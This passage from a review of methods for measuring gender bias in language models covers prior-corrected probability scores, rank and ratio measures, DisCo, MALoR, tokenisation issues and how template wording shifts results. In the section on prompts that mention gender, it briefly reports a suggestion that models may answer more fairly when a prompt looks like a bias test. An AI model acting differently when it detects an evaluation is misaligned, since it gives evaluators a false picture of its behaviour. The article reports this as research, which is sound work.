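The result is positive if the word "programmer" makes "he" more likely than it was without a profession, and negative if it makes "he" less likely. The same steps give a value for "she", and the difference between the two values is the log probability bias score:

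$$\text{score}=\log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(\text{he})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})}-\log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(\text{she})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

Rearranging the terms makes the role of the prior clearer:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}(\text{he})}{p_{\text{tgt}}(\text{she})}-\log\frac{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

The first term is the model's preference for "he" when it can see the profession, and the second is its preference when it can't. The score subtracts the second because a common word can get a high probability simply by being common, as *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) points out for names such as "John".

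*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* reports that in "[MASK] is a doctor.", BERT gives "He" a probability of 62% and "She" 32%. Suppose the prior for "[MASK] is a [MASK]." is 50% for "He" and 20% for "She" (both numbers are invented). The first term is then log(0.62/0.32), or 0.66, and the second is log(0.50/0.20), or 0.92. The score is 0.66 − 0.92 = −0.26, so "doctor" leans female relative to the prior, although "He" is almost twice as likely as "She". This is because adding the profession multiplied the probability of "She" by 1.6 and that of "He" by only 1.24.

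The sign of the score depends heavily on the prior. If the invented prior for "She" were 30% instead of 20%, the second term would be 0.51 and the score would be +0.15, even though the prediction about doctors had not changed. Within one template, however, every profession that fills a single blank has the same prior, so changing it moves all their scores up or down together and leaves their order unchanged. The order of the professions is therefore safer evidence than whether a score is above or below zero. Researchers disagree about whether to subtract the prior at all.

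The log probability bias score compares two targets. Jaimeen Ahn and Alice Oh extended it to more groups, such as nationalities, with the Categorical Bias Score, which is included in the software package *FairLangProc* (2025). This score is the variance of the logarithms from step 4 across all groups. It is zero if the attribute changes the probability of every group by the same factor. With only two groups, it equals a quarter of the squared log probability bias score, so it doesn't show which group the attribute favours.

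### What the score found in BERT

Kurita and colleagues tested their score on five of the WEAT categories and ran a cosine version of WEAT on BERT for comparison. For the cosine version they put the words into templates such as "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]" and took vectors from BERT's last layer, hiding the target when they computed the attribute's vector and the reverse. An asterisk marks the effects that are significant at the 1% level:

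| Category | Cosine WEAT on BERT | Log probability bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European American and African American, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male and female, career and family | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male and female, mathematics and arts | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Male and female, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96* |

The probability score detects all five associations, including the uncontroversial one between flowers and pleasant words, while the cosine test detects none. Mathematics and science also give similar results, unlike in May and colleagues' sentence test. Kurita and colleagues conclude that their method is more sensitive.

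The probability test's advantage over the cosine test is smaller in effect size than in statistical significance. All five cosine effects point in the expected direction. The one for science is nearly as large as the probability test's, and the one for race is larger. Significance also depends on how many items a test can shuffle. The cosine test shuffled the targets. Kurita and colleagues had removed targets missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five African American names. The probability test shuffled the attributes instead.

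The two tests also use different words. Many of the original targets made the templates ungrammatical, which lowered their probabilities, so Kurita and colleagues replaced them with a few common words for their own score. The career test, which originally compared names, became a test of "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women" in sentences such as "[TARGET] is interested in [ATTRIBUTE]". The race test replaced names with "black" and "white", as in "[TARGET] people are [ATTRIBUTE]". These choices are sensible, but the new method and the new words could each account for part of the improvement. The prior probably accounts for none of it. If each attribute fills one blank, a target's career and family scores all contain the same prior, which cancels like any other shared lean in WEAT. Puttick and colleagues compute their effect size in much the same way, with the logarithm from step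 4 in place of the cosine, so the prior cancels there too.

The prior matters a great deal in the other experiment, which counts how many attributes lean male. Kurita and colleagues took the 1,000 best-paid entries from a list of 6,882 county employees in Maryland, lists of positive and negative character traits, and a database of 17,649 technology skills. They put job titles and traits into "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]" and skills into "[TARGET] can do [ATTRIBUTE]", and compared "he" with "she":

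| Attributes | Share leaning male |
|---|---|
| Job titles of the best-paid employees | 88.5% |
| Positive traits | 80.0% |
| Negative traits | 78.9% |
| Technology skills | 84.0% |

Kurita and colleagues read these shares as a strong preference for male pronouns, which could do harm in software that filters job applications. The shares support an overall preference, but they are poor evidence for a stereotype about well-paid work. The experiment has no list of badly paid jobs for comparison, and the model prefers male pronouns almost equally often for compliments and insults, so most of the preference seems to have little to do with what the words mean.

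The zero point may be part of the explanation. In "[MASK] is [MASK]", nothing indicates that the sentence is about a person, and the first word could be "it" or "this". A job title or character trait shows that the subject is a person, which should make both "he" and "she" more likely. If it raises the probability of "he" slightly more than that of "she", nearly every attribute will lean male. A share also counts small and large leans equally, so a small shift in the prior can change it by moving many attributes across zero.

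### Ratios and ranks

A simpler score leaves out the prior and divides the probability of "he" by that of "she". Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, computed this raw ratio for 923 professions in "[MASK] is a [profession]" and "[MASK] works as a [profession]". A ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio for "doctor" in the example above is 1.94. They computed a second ratio, corrected for the prior, whose logarithm is the log probability bias score.

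To test how stable such scores are, the researchers measured them repeatedly while models were being trained. RoBERTa's training ran for a million steps, and its general performance levelled off long before the halfway point, but the raw ratios kept changing in the second half. Their standard deviation over time was 21% of the mean for the steadiest profession and 95% for the least steady. The ratios did not fluctuate more for rare professions or for those where the model gave the two pronouns a low combined probability.

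Tang and Jiang also compared five training runs of BERT that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The professions' scores correlated at only about 0.6 between runs, so a profession's score describes one trained copy of BERT and can't be taken as a property of BERT in general or of its training text.

Correcting for the prior made runs harder to compare. The size of the fluctuations differed clearly from run to run with the corrected ratio, and much less with the raw one. Tang and Jiang attribute this to the prior, which comes from a single template and varies a lot, and they warn against relying on such an estimate. Averaging the prior over several templates would help, but each template would still need its own prior for the subtraction to make sense.

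A test can also ignore the probabilities and compare the pronouns' positions in the model's list of predictions. *RobBERT* (Delobelle, Winters and Berendt, 2020) does this for the Dutch model of that name, using the difference in rank between the two pronouns for each profession. In its charts, a positive difference means that "she" comes before "he". Ranks are easy to explain and to summarize as counts. *FairDistillation* (2022) reports that the original RobBERT put the feminine pronoun first for one profession, while a smaller version trained to reduce stereotypes did so for 15.

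But a rank does not show how far apart two predictions are, as three invented cases make clear:

| Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Words ranked between them | Difference in rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 32% | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1% | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| 3.0% | 2.8% | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

The first two cases get the same rank score, although in the second the model gives "she" almost no probability. The third gets the largest rank score, although the model gives the two pronouns almost equal probability. Its score is large because ten other words fit the blank about equally well. Changes in rank are hard to interpret for the same reason. *FairDistillation* reports that words associated with women moved up by 3.5 places on average, which could be a large change in probability near the top of the list or a negligible one further down.

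Since the likelier pronoun always has the better rank, the rank difference and the raw ratio always agree on which pronoun a profession favours. The log probability bias score can disagree with both, as it does for "doctor" with the first invented prior. Researchers have used both approaches on the same Dutch professions. *RobBERTje* (2022), which presents a family of smaller models derived from RobBERT, uses the log probability bias score. By this measure, RobBERT shows some stereotyping, while all but one of the smaller models score on the opposite side of zero. Such a score means that the professions shifted the balance of the pronouns against the stereotype, compared with a sentence that names no profession, but these models may still rank "he" above "she".

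### Counting the top answers

All these scores require the researcher to choose the attributes in advance, so they can't reveal a stereotype that nobody thought to test. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) reversed the test in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. Their method, DisCo (short for "discovery of correlations"), names the person and has the model fill in the attribute, as in "Maria studied [MASK] at college". It records the three most likely words for each person and checks whether any word appears more often for one gender than the other.

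Suppose a model ranks "art" among its top three words for 60 of 100 female names and 30 of 100 male names (invented numbers). A chi-squared test, which compares these counts with those expected if gender made no difference, gives a value of 18.2, and the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is about 0.00002. Because DisCo runs this test for many words, it applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The final score is the average number of words per template that meet this stricter threshold.

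One version of DisCo uses first names that belong to one gender in more than 80% of US records. The other uses nouns such as "the poetess". Webster and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Model | Nouns | Names |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| ALBERT large | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| BERT base | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| BERT large | 1.0 | 3.4 |

ALBERT is a more compact relative of BERT. A score of 3.7 means that in a typical template, between three and four answers depend significantly on the gender of the name. The answers "art" and "music" consistently depended on gender for subjects of study, as did "play", "cook" and "read" for activities. To check whether chance could produce such scores, Webster and colleagues divided the names and nouns at random instead of by gender. Every score was then 0.0 or 0.1. This check is a better safeguard than a p-value alone because it runs the whole procedure on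 data without a gender difference.

The two versions can give different results for the same model. ALBERT large has no gendered answers for nouns but more than three per template for names. Webster and colleagues also retrained BERT large on Wikipedia text to which they had added a gender-swapped copy of each gendered sentence, for example changing "the man who pioneered" to "the woman who pioneered". The score for nouns fell from 1.0 to 0.1, but the score for names fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. The swaps used the same list of nouns as the test, and that list did not include names. Someone who looked only at the score for nouns would have concluded that the retraining removed nearly all of the association.

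DisCo's score has no fixed maximum to help interpret it, and Webster and colleagues present it as descriptive. It also depends on the length of the word list. With 10 names of each gender and the same proportions as above, 6 against 3, the chi-squared value would be 1.8 and "art" would not count, even though the model behaves identically. Like a rank, the top-three cut-off is crude, because a word in third place counts fully and a word just behind it does not count at all. According to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Anne Lauscher and colleagues later replaced the cut-off with a probability threshold of 10%.

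### Averaging over many templates

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, return to the raw ratio but average it over far more sentences. Their measure is called MALoR, for "mean absolute log of ratio":

$$\text{MALoR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}(\text{he})}{p_{ij}(\text{she})}\right|$$

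For each of M = 60 occupations, one averages the logarithm of the ratio over N = 51 templates, then drops the minus sign if there is one, and finally averages over the occupations. The logarithm has base 2, so a value of 1 means that one pronoun is twice as likely as the other. Hossain and colleagues repeated the test with "his" and "her" in 51 other templates:

| Model | he/she | his/her |
|---|---|---|
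| BERT base | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| BERT large | 1.98 | 2.55 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| RoBERTa base | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.79 | 1.81 |
| ALBERT base | 0.62 | 2.58 |
| ALBERT large | 0.25 | 2.26 |

In BERT base, the favoured pronoun is typically 2.4 times as likely as the other (2 to the power 1.27). Which model looks most biased depends on the pair of words. ALBERT base has the second-lowest score for "he" and "she" but the highest for "his" and "her". In ALBERT large, the typical ratio rises from 1.2 for the first pair to 4.8 for the second.

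MALoR's main contribution is averaging over templates, which limits the influence of any single odd sentence. But nearly all the templates for "he" and "she" are about ambition or confidence ("dreams of being a good engineer", "is determined to be a successful engineer"), and two of them appear twice in the published list. The average is therefore a good estimate of what a model predicts in sentences about career hopes, but other kinds of sentences could give a different average.

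A more serious drawback of dropping the minus signs is that MALoR then combines an overall male preference and a stereotype in one number. Hossain and colleagues drop the signs so that male and female leanings do not cancel out, which would make a model that assigns engineering to men and nursing to women look neutral. But suppose one model makes "he" twice as likely as "she" for both engineers and nurses, while another does so for engineers and makes "she" twice as likely as "he" for nurses. Both have a MALoR of 1, although only the second treats the two professions differently. The values for individual occupations, before the signs are dropped, would show this difference.

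The same ambiguity affects the paper's main result. BERT base's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08 after further training on sentences that each appeared in both a "he" and a "she" version. These sentences contained the same pronouns and the same 60 occupations as the test. The fall shows that the model learned to treat the two pronouns as about equally likely in such sentences, but it doesn't show how much of the original 1.27 was stereotype. Hossain and colleagues also call MALoR more reliable than the log probability bias score and DisCo, based on a comparison of the methods' properties. They did not run the methods side by side.

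### Words that do not fit one blank

A [MASK] stands for one token, and models split words that are missing from their vocabulary into several tokens. This matters more for the prior, where the profession has to be hidden, than when the profession is visible and the model has all of its tokens as input while predicting the pronoun. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) uses one blank per token, so "My son is a medical records technician" becomes "My [MASK] is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]". Professions with long names then have a different prior from those with short names, and some of the difference in their scores may come from the number of blanks. To limit the problem, Bartl and colleagues shortened official job titles, for example from "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" to "bookkeeper".

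If the hidden word consists of several tokens, the model's output doesn't give a single probability for it. Hossain and colleagues therefore left RoBERTa and ALBERT out of their test with names. They also doubt the pronoun results for these models because both split "engineer" into pieces. That objection seems too strong, since the profession is visible in the pronoun test. The split may also not occur in a full sentence. *Guilt by Association* (2026) explains that tokenisers of the type RoBERTa uses have separate entries for a word with and without a space before it. "Engineer" without the space can therefore be split differently from "engineer" in the middle of a sentence.

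Capital letters cause a similar problem. Tang and Jiang looked up "he" for a version of BERT that ignores capitals but "He" for RoBERTa, where the lower-case form would be the wrong word at the start of a sentence. *Guilt by Association* avoids the choice by adding up the probabilities of "She", "she", "Female" and "female", with and without the space, and doing the same for the male words. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion language models, a newer kind of text generator that starts with only blanks and fills them in gradually. It adds up the probabilities of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" over all the blanks before the model has written anything. This takes one run of the model, whereas generating 120 stories and counting their pronouns takes 11,520 runs.

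Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that scoring a word with several tokens by hiding one piece at a time and adding up the log probabilities makes rare words look far too likely. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and the hidden piece can be predicted from the other two, however surprising the word would be in that sentence. Their method also hides the pieces that come after the one being scored. The model then has to predict "so" from the rest of the sentence, "uven" with "so" visible, and "ir" with both visible. Hiding all the pieces every time makes split words look too unlikely.

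Kauf and Ivanova's correction matters most where many words are split into pieces. On a large set of sentence pairs that tests grammar, it raised BERT base's score only from 84.2 to 84.7 and RoBERTa base's from 85.4 to 86.7. It can matter more in bias tests, because names for social groups are often rare words. This applies particularly to sentence-pair tests such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which count how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences. *AmchiBias* (2026), a similar test for communities in the Indian state of Goa, adopts the correction because models trained mainly on Hindi and Marathi are likely to split names like "Tarvotti" and "Mundkar". Without it, a model could appear to prefer a sentence about one community only because that community's name has more pieces.

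## How much does the wording of the template change the result?

All the scores described so far depend on sentences that researchers wrote, and an equally reasonable sentence can give a different result. Rewording a template can raise or lower every profession's score together, which may turn a male lean into a female one. It can also change the order of the professions, which is a more serious problem because the order is the most reliable part of a fill-in-the-blank result.

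### Neutral templates that disagree

If neutral templates add nothing to the word in the slot, any two of them should detect the same bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a study led by Pieter Delobelle, tested this on the base version of BERT. It used eight neutral templates from SEAT, such as "This is the [word]", and a ninth from Kurita and colleagues, "The [word] is a [MASK]". It also used two unbleached (non-neutral) templates as controls.

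The team drew 20 random subsets from lists of stereotypically male and female professions, with ten professions of each kind per subset, and computed a bias score for every subset with every template. Some subsets contain more strongly stereotyped professions than others. Two templates that measure the same bias should produce their highest scores on the same subsets, so the correlation between their scores should be close to 1.

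With the [CLS] vector, the correlations between scores for the 55 pairs of templates ranged from −0.57 to 0.78, and only 20 were significant. Scores from "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), even though the templates contain the same words. "It is the [word]" and "The [word] is a person", both classed as neutral, had a correlation of −0.48, so subsets that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other.

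Templates agree much better when the vector comes from the word itself, with 34 of the 55 correlations significant, all of them positive and the highest 0.97. The team also compared six ways of obtaining a vector. The four that use the word's own vector correlated with each other at 0.69 to 0.90, while correlations involving a [CLS] vector were between 0.21 and 0.68. This supports Tan and Celis's switch to word vectors, although templates can agree and still measure something other than a stereotype.

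With only 20 subsets, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so some templates with weak correlations may still agree moderately. Correlations also don't measure differences in level. If every subset scored higher on one template than on another by the same amount, the two templates would correlate perfectly.

### A test of neutrality

The team also tested the templates' neutrality directly, by comparing BERT's predictions for the empty slot. By their definition, two templates are neutral if BERT gives each word the same probability in both. They measured departures from this with relative entropy:

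$$D(t_i\,\|\,t_1)=\sum_w t_i(w)\,\ln\frac{t_i(w)}{t_1(w)}$$

Here t<sub>i</sub>(w) is the probability of word w in the slot of template i, and t<sub>1</sub>(w) is its probability in the reference template, "This is the [word]". The relative entropy is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose only "man" and "woman" could fill the slot. If the reference gave them 60% and 40% and another template gave them 90% and 10%, the relative entropy would be 0.23.

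| Template | Type | All words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| That is the [word] | neutral | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| There is the [word] | neutral | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Here is the [word] | neutral | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| The [word] is here | neutral | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| The [word] is there | neutral | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| The [word] is a person | neutral | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| It is the [word] | neutral | 0.73 | 0.05 |
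| The [word] is a [MASK] | neutral | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| The [word] is an engineer | unbleached | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| The [word] is a nurse with superior technical skills | unbleached | 5.02 | 0.72 |

The 2021 preprint of *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* has both columns of figures, while the 2022 published version keeps only the column for gendered words, with the same numbers. Both versions conclude that the neutral templates are clearly closer to the reference than the unbleached ones. This is true in the column for all words. In the column for gendered words, however, "The [word] is a [MASK]" (0.83) is further from the reference than the sentence about the nurse (0.72). This exception matters because, when [word] is masked, the template is almost the same as "[MASK] is a [MASK]", which supplies the pronoun prior.

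Two templates with low relative entropy can still give different bias scores. "It is the [word]" and "The [word] is a person" are both close to the reference on gendered words, at 0.05 and 0.17, but their [CLS] scores had a correlation of −0.48. Relative entropy compares predictions for an empty slot, whereas the bias scores come from vectors of sentences with the slot filled. The choice of "This is the [word]" as the reference is also arbitrary. The team advises caution with neutral templates until there is a validated way to select them.

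### Edits that keep the meaning

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured how much rewording a template raises or lowers the scores. They edited templates from earlier studies by hand, for example by changing the tense, using a synonym or making an active sentence passive. A small group of language-processing experts voted on which edits to keep. The researchers then compared the original and edited templates on four tasks, all with the base version of RoBERTa.

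For the fill-in-the-blank task they used the log probability bias score and counted how many character traits lean male:

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE] | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all four edited templates | 52.5% | 55.3% |

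Changing "is" to "was" in the template switches one model from associating most traits with women to associating most of them with men. Using the original template, Kurita and colleagues had found that BERT associated about 80% of traits with men. Changing the wording can therefore change the share about as much as changing the model.

Each template has its own pronoun prior, and a small shift in that prior may explain much of the change, as with Kurita and colleagues' shares. In each of the three templates listed, positive and negative traits have nearly the same share. One would expect this if rewording mainly moved the zero point and kept the traits in the same order. Seshadri and colleagues do not report the order, so this explanation remains untested.

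The other three tasks involve no pronoun prior, but their results changed too. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "A doctor bought a coat" neither implies nor contradicts "A woman bought a coat", so the right answer is "neutral". With the original template, the share of neutral answers was 11.4 percentage points lower for female words than for male words. In the passive voice ("A coat was bought by a woman"), the share was 17.5 points higher for female words. The original test has about two million sentence pairs, so chance can't explain the reversal.

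Results were steadier for sentiment analysis, where the model judges whether a text is positive or negative and the test compares sentences that differ only in a gendered word. Of 40 edited templates, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine of these no longer showed a significant difference in favour of men, three newly showed one, and one switched to favouring women. In total, 28 of the 40 gave men significantly more positive scores. The one reversal came from a template with the phrase "found himself/herself", and several of its edits drop this second gendered word, so they change more than the style.

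For toxicity detection, the researchers measured how unevenly the model's errors fall on different social groups. After the edits, the unevenness fell from 7.69 to 5.78 for false alarms and rose from 1.22 to 2.77 for missed toxic sentences. False alarms were still more uneven, but someone who requires both figures to stay below a fixed limit could reach a different decision about the same model.

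Scoring each sentence pair with a yes-or-no verdict makes small effects of rewording look larger. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*, paraphrased 100 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs three to five times each and checked whether a model still preferred the stereotyped sentence. For gender, the verdict was the same for the original pair and its paraphrases in 71% of cases with DistilBERT and 67% with BERT base, but in only 43% with RoBERTa large and 38% with the largest ALBERT. Most differences in log-likelihood between the two sentences of a pair were tiny, between −0.25 and 0.25, so almost any change of words could reverse the verdict. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya suggest treating such pairs as ties, which would remove many of the reversals.

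### Templates and sentences from Wikipedia

In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) compared how GPT-2 responds to invented templates and to sentences from real text. GPT-2 predicts the next word instead of a hidden one. They used 17 short templates, such as "The metalsmith said that". They also collected sentences about professions from Wikipedia and shortened them so that a pronoun could follow, as in "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where".

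For each prompt they took the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", ignoring its sign. They also replaced the profession in the templates with "person". The average differences were:

| Version of GPT-2 | Templates | Templates with "person" | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.060 |
| Medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.042 |
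| Large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.038 |

The gap is about three to five times as large with templates as with Wikipedia sentences. Alnegheimish and colleagues conclude that short templates mostly bring out the model's default preference for "he", because they give it little information about the profession. Between 56% and 77% of the gap remains when "person" replaces the profession, which is good evidence that such a default exists.

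The comparison with Wikipedia is less convincing, because a difference in probability also depends on how likely any pronoun is at that point. Templates that end in "because" have an average gap of 0.167, compared with 0.064 for those that end in "that", but the ratio of "he" to "she" is nearly the same in both groups, at 2.5 and 2.3. A pronoun is more likely after "because", so a similar imbalance produces a larger gap.

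Many of the Wikipedia prompts end in "where", and a pronoun may be less likely to follow that word. This could partly explain why their gaps are small. Alnegheimish and colleagues give ratios only for the templates, so we cannot tell from their figures whether it does. The Wikipedia sentences also define a profession in general, while the templates describe one person doing something. The researchers warn against calling either kind of prompt more accurate.

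### Treating templates as a sample

Another response is to accept that templates vary and include the variation in the statistics. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, do this with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that separates the effect of interest from variation among the test materials. For each sentence they compute the association score a, which is the logarithm from step 4 of the log probability bias score. They then fit this equation:

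$$a=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{male}+u_{\text{template}}+v_{\text{word}}+\varepsilon$$

The variable "male" is 1 if the gendered word is male and 0 if it is female, so β<sub>1</sub> is the average difference in score between male and female words, which serves as the bias score. The term u is the amount by which a particular template raises or lowers all scores, and v is the same for a particular trait word or profession. The model treats u and v as random draws from larger populations of templates and words. The term ε is the remaining variation.

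Sentences also count unequally, each weighted by 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity. Pseudo-perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the words of a sentence when each is hidden in turn. For BERT-large, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" has one of 13.8, so the first sentence counts almost eight times as much.

The last addition is an effect size, R², the share of the variation in association scores that gender accounts for. Shrestha and colleagues use a convention in which an R² from 0.01 to 0.09 is small, up to 0.25 medium and up to 0.64 large. They treat anything below 0.01 as unbiased, even if it is statistically significant, which is a sensible precaution in a test with thousands of sentences.

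They applied the method to two earlier studies of BERT's base version. The first three rows below repeat the profession test by Bartl and colleagues. The last repeats a 2022 test by Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček with gender-neutral nouns such as "chef" and "victim". Positive scores favour men:

| Test words | Original score | Score from the mixed model | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions with a balanced workforce | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
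| Mostly female professions | −1.18 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| Mostly male professions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 104 neutral nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Rewording the template doesn't change the direction of any of the four scores. Three barely change in size, but the score for female professions shrinks by 30%. The balanced professions and the neutral nouns have almost the same score, but gender accounts for 13% of the variation (R²) in one group and only 6% in the other.

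The method keeps unusual sentences from having too much influence and shows whether a difference is large compared with the rest of the variation. But its template term cannot represent the main problem that Seshadri and colleagues found. The term u raises or lowers the scores for male and female words by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference between them. The gap itself, β<sub>1</sub>, is the same for every template. To let the gap vary, the equation would need another random term:

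$$a=\beta_0+(\beta_1+s_{\text{template}})\,\text{male}+u_{\text{template}}+v_{\text{word}}+\varepsilon$$

If the equation includes s, large disagreements between templates would make the estimate of β<sub>1</sub> less certain. Without s, the estimate can look precise even if the templates contradict each other.

The study's own templates differ in this way. Two of the six describe a person plainly, as in "my mother is cautious", and four include the word "personality", as in "my father possesses a cautious personality". With the large version of BERT, the plain templates gave male-leaning scores of 1.05 to 2.50 on all nine traits tested. The "personality" templates gave scores between −0.32 and 0.33, too small to count as bias. For empathy, the score was 2.49 with the plain templates, 0.07 with the "personality" templates, and 0.99 with all six combined. The combined score therefore depends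 on how many templates of each kind the researchers included. Simple averaging would give about 1.7 for empathy with four plain templates and two "personality" templates, compared with about 0.9 for the mix they used.

Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the word "personality" makes the test less able to detect bias. Another possible explanation is the prior, which is measured with both words hidden. As in Kurita and colleagues' test, a plain template with both words hidden need not be about a person, so adding any trait may raise the probability of male words more than that of female words. A template that contains "personality" is already about a person, so adding a trait would have less of this effect.

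No regression can turn six chosen templates into a random sample. The researchers looked for common patterns in Wikipedia, a collection of books, and sentences written by GPT-4, then selected the final templates by hand. This is more systematic than inventing them, but the result still describes only sentences like these six, and six are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary. Each language model also supplies its own weights, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from which sentences counted most.

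### What the trait ratings show

Shrestha and colleagues used the method to test whether seven masked language models associate positive personality and character traits with one gender. They combined 94 pairs of gendered words with adjectives for nine traits, including agreeableness, emotional stability and serenity. Neither version of ALBERT showed any bias between men and women. The large version of BERT associated all nine traits more with men, and the large version of RoBERTa associated all nine more with women, mostly with small effects. The results also depended on the choice of gendered words, and eight of BERT's nine scores fell by more than a third when the researchers cut the 94 pairs to seven common ones.

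The researchers also compared the scores with psychological studies, in which women rate themselves higher than men on agreeableness. RoBERTa's lean matches this finding and BERT's contradicts it. A further experiment makes RoBERTa's match look accidental. The researchers added the opposite of each adjective, such as "impatient" for "patient", and reversed the sign of the opposite's score. RoBERTa's score then went from −0.70 to −0.01 for agreeableness and from −1.00 to −0.08 for serenity. Only resourcefulness kept a clear lean.

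For the scores to cancel like this, RoBERTa must lean towards female words for "impatient" as well as "patient". Shrestha and colleagues point out that most of the negative sentences are more natural to RoBERTa, perhaps because it was trained on a lot of news. A general lean towards female words in these templates would explain the result more simply, and would mean that most of the scores for positive traits had little to do with the traits.

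The same problem affects newer models. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found that Llama 3.1 gives both "are good at math" and "are bad at math" a higher probability after "girls" than after "boys". Across nine model configurations and four languages, between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes they tested produced such a contradiction. A test with only one of the two statements would have shown a bias in each case. Stepanova and colleagues therefore subtract the girl-boy difference for one statement from the difference for the other, which in this example leaves a small association between boys and being good at math.

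### Prompts that mention gender

Wording can also reveal what a test is about. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) examined this in six instruction-following models, including Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5. Their prompts describe a person with a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and they measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Only some of the prompts mention gender. In one pair, the first prompt asks for "the word" that comes to mind and the second asks for "the gendered pronoun".

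Gao and Kreiss measured the change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the three pronouns' shares, which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. Mentioning gender produced an average change of about 0.6 in most models, though much less in Llama. "They" consistently became more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned to give fairer answers to prompts that look like bias tests. They add that ordinary learning from such texts would be enough to explain this, even if the models weren't aware of being tested.

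Some of the effect may come from the prompts. Asking for a gendered pronoun rather than a word changes the request as well as its wording. In the published list of prompts, the multiple-choice question that doesn't mention gender offers "he" and "she", while the one that mentions gender offers "he" and "they". That difference alone could make "they" more frequent.

Gao and Kreiss also reran two existing benchmarks with small additions. In one, they put "Gender Bias Test:" before each question to four Flan-T5 models. The bias score fell in all eight comparisons, for example from 0.85 to 0.24, and for one model it changed sign, from 0.42 to −0.10. The variety of the answers also fell in all eight, and a model that gives the same answer to nearly every question will get a low bias score even if it is no fairer.

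Rewording still affects recent chat models, but its effect is easy to overstate because these models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) separated the two causes by asking eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 statements about gender, race and other characteristics. Across three equivalent wordings, 10.5% of the answers changed, compared with 6.3% when the researchers asked the same question three times. So a good part of the apparent sensitivity to wording was variation between repeated runs. BERT doesn't vary in this way, because it always gives the same probabilities for the same sentence.

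Different wording can change which model appears most biased, even when the direction of the bias stays the same. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a question-answering test for Bangladesh, used three wordings. All the bias scores stayed positive, but GPT-4.1-mini's score on the English questions ranged from 0.26 to 0.48. On the Bangla questions, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, although a change of software between the runs may have contributed. *BanglaBBQ* recommends comparing models only under the same prompt, but another prompt might still produce a different ranking.

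Using many templates is a better safeguard and need not require more answers. Gan and colleagues simulated tests with 200 answers per model and compared the scores with the average over 360 templates. Single-template tests differed from this average by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for tests that drew templates and statements at random. Single-template tests also ranked 21% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% for the random draws. The researchers chose the 360 templates, so the smaller error shows only that a random draw represents that collection well.

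## What can a control template show?

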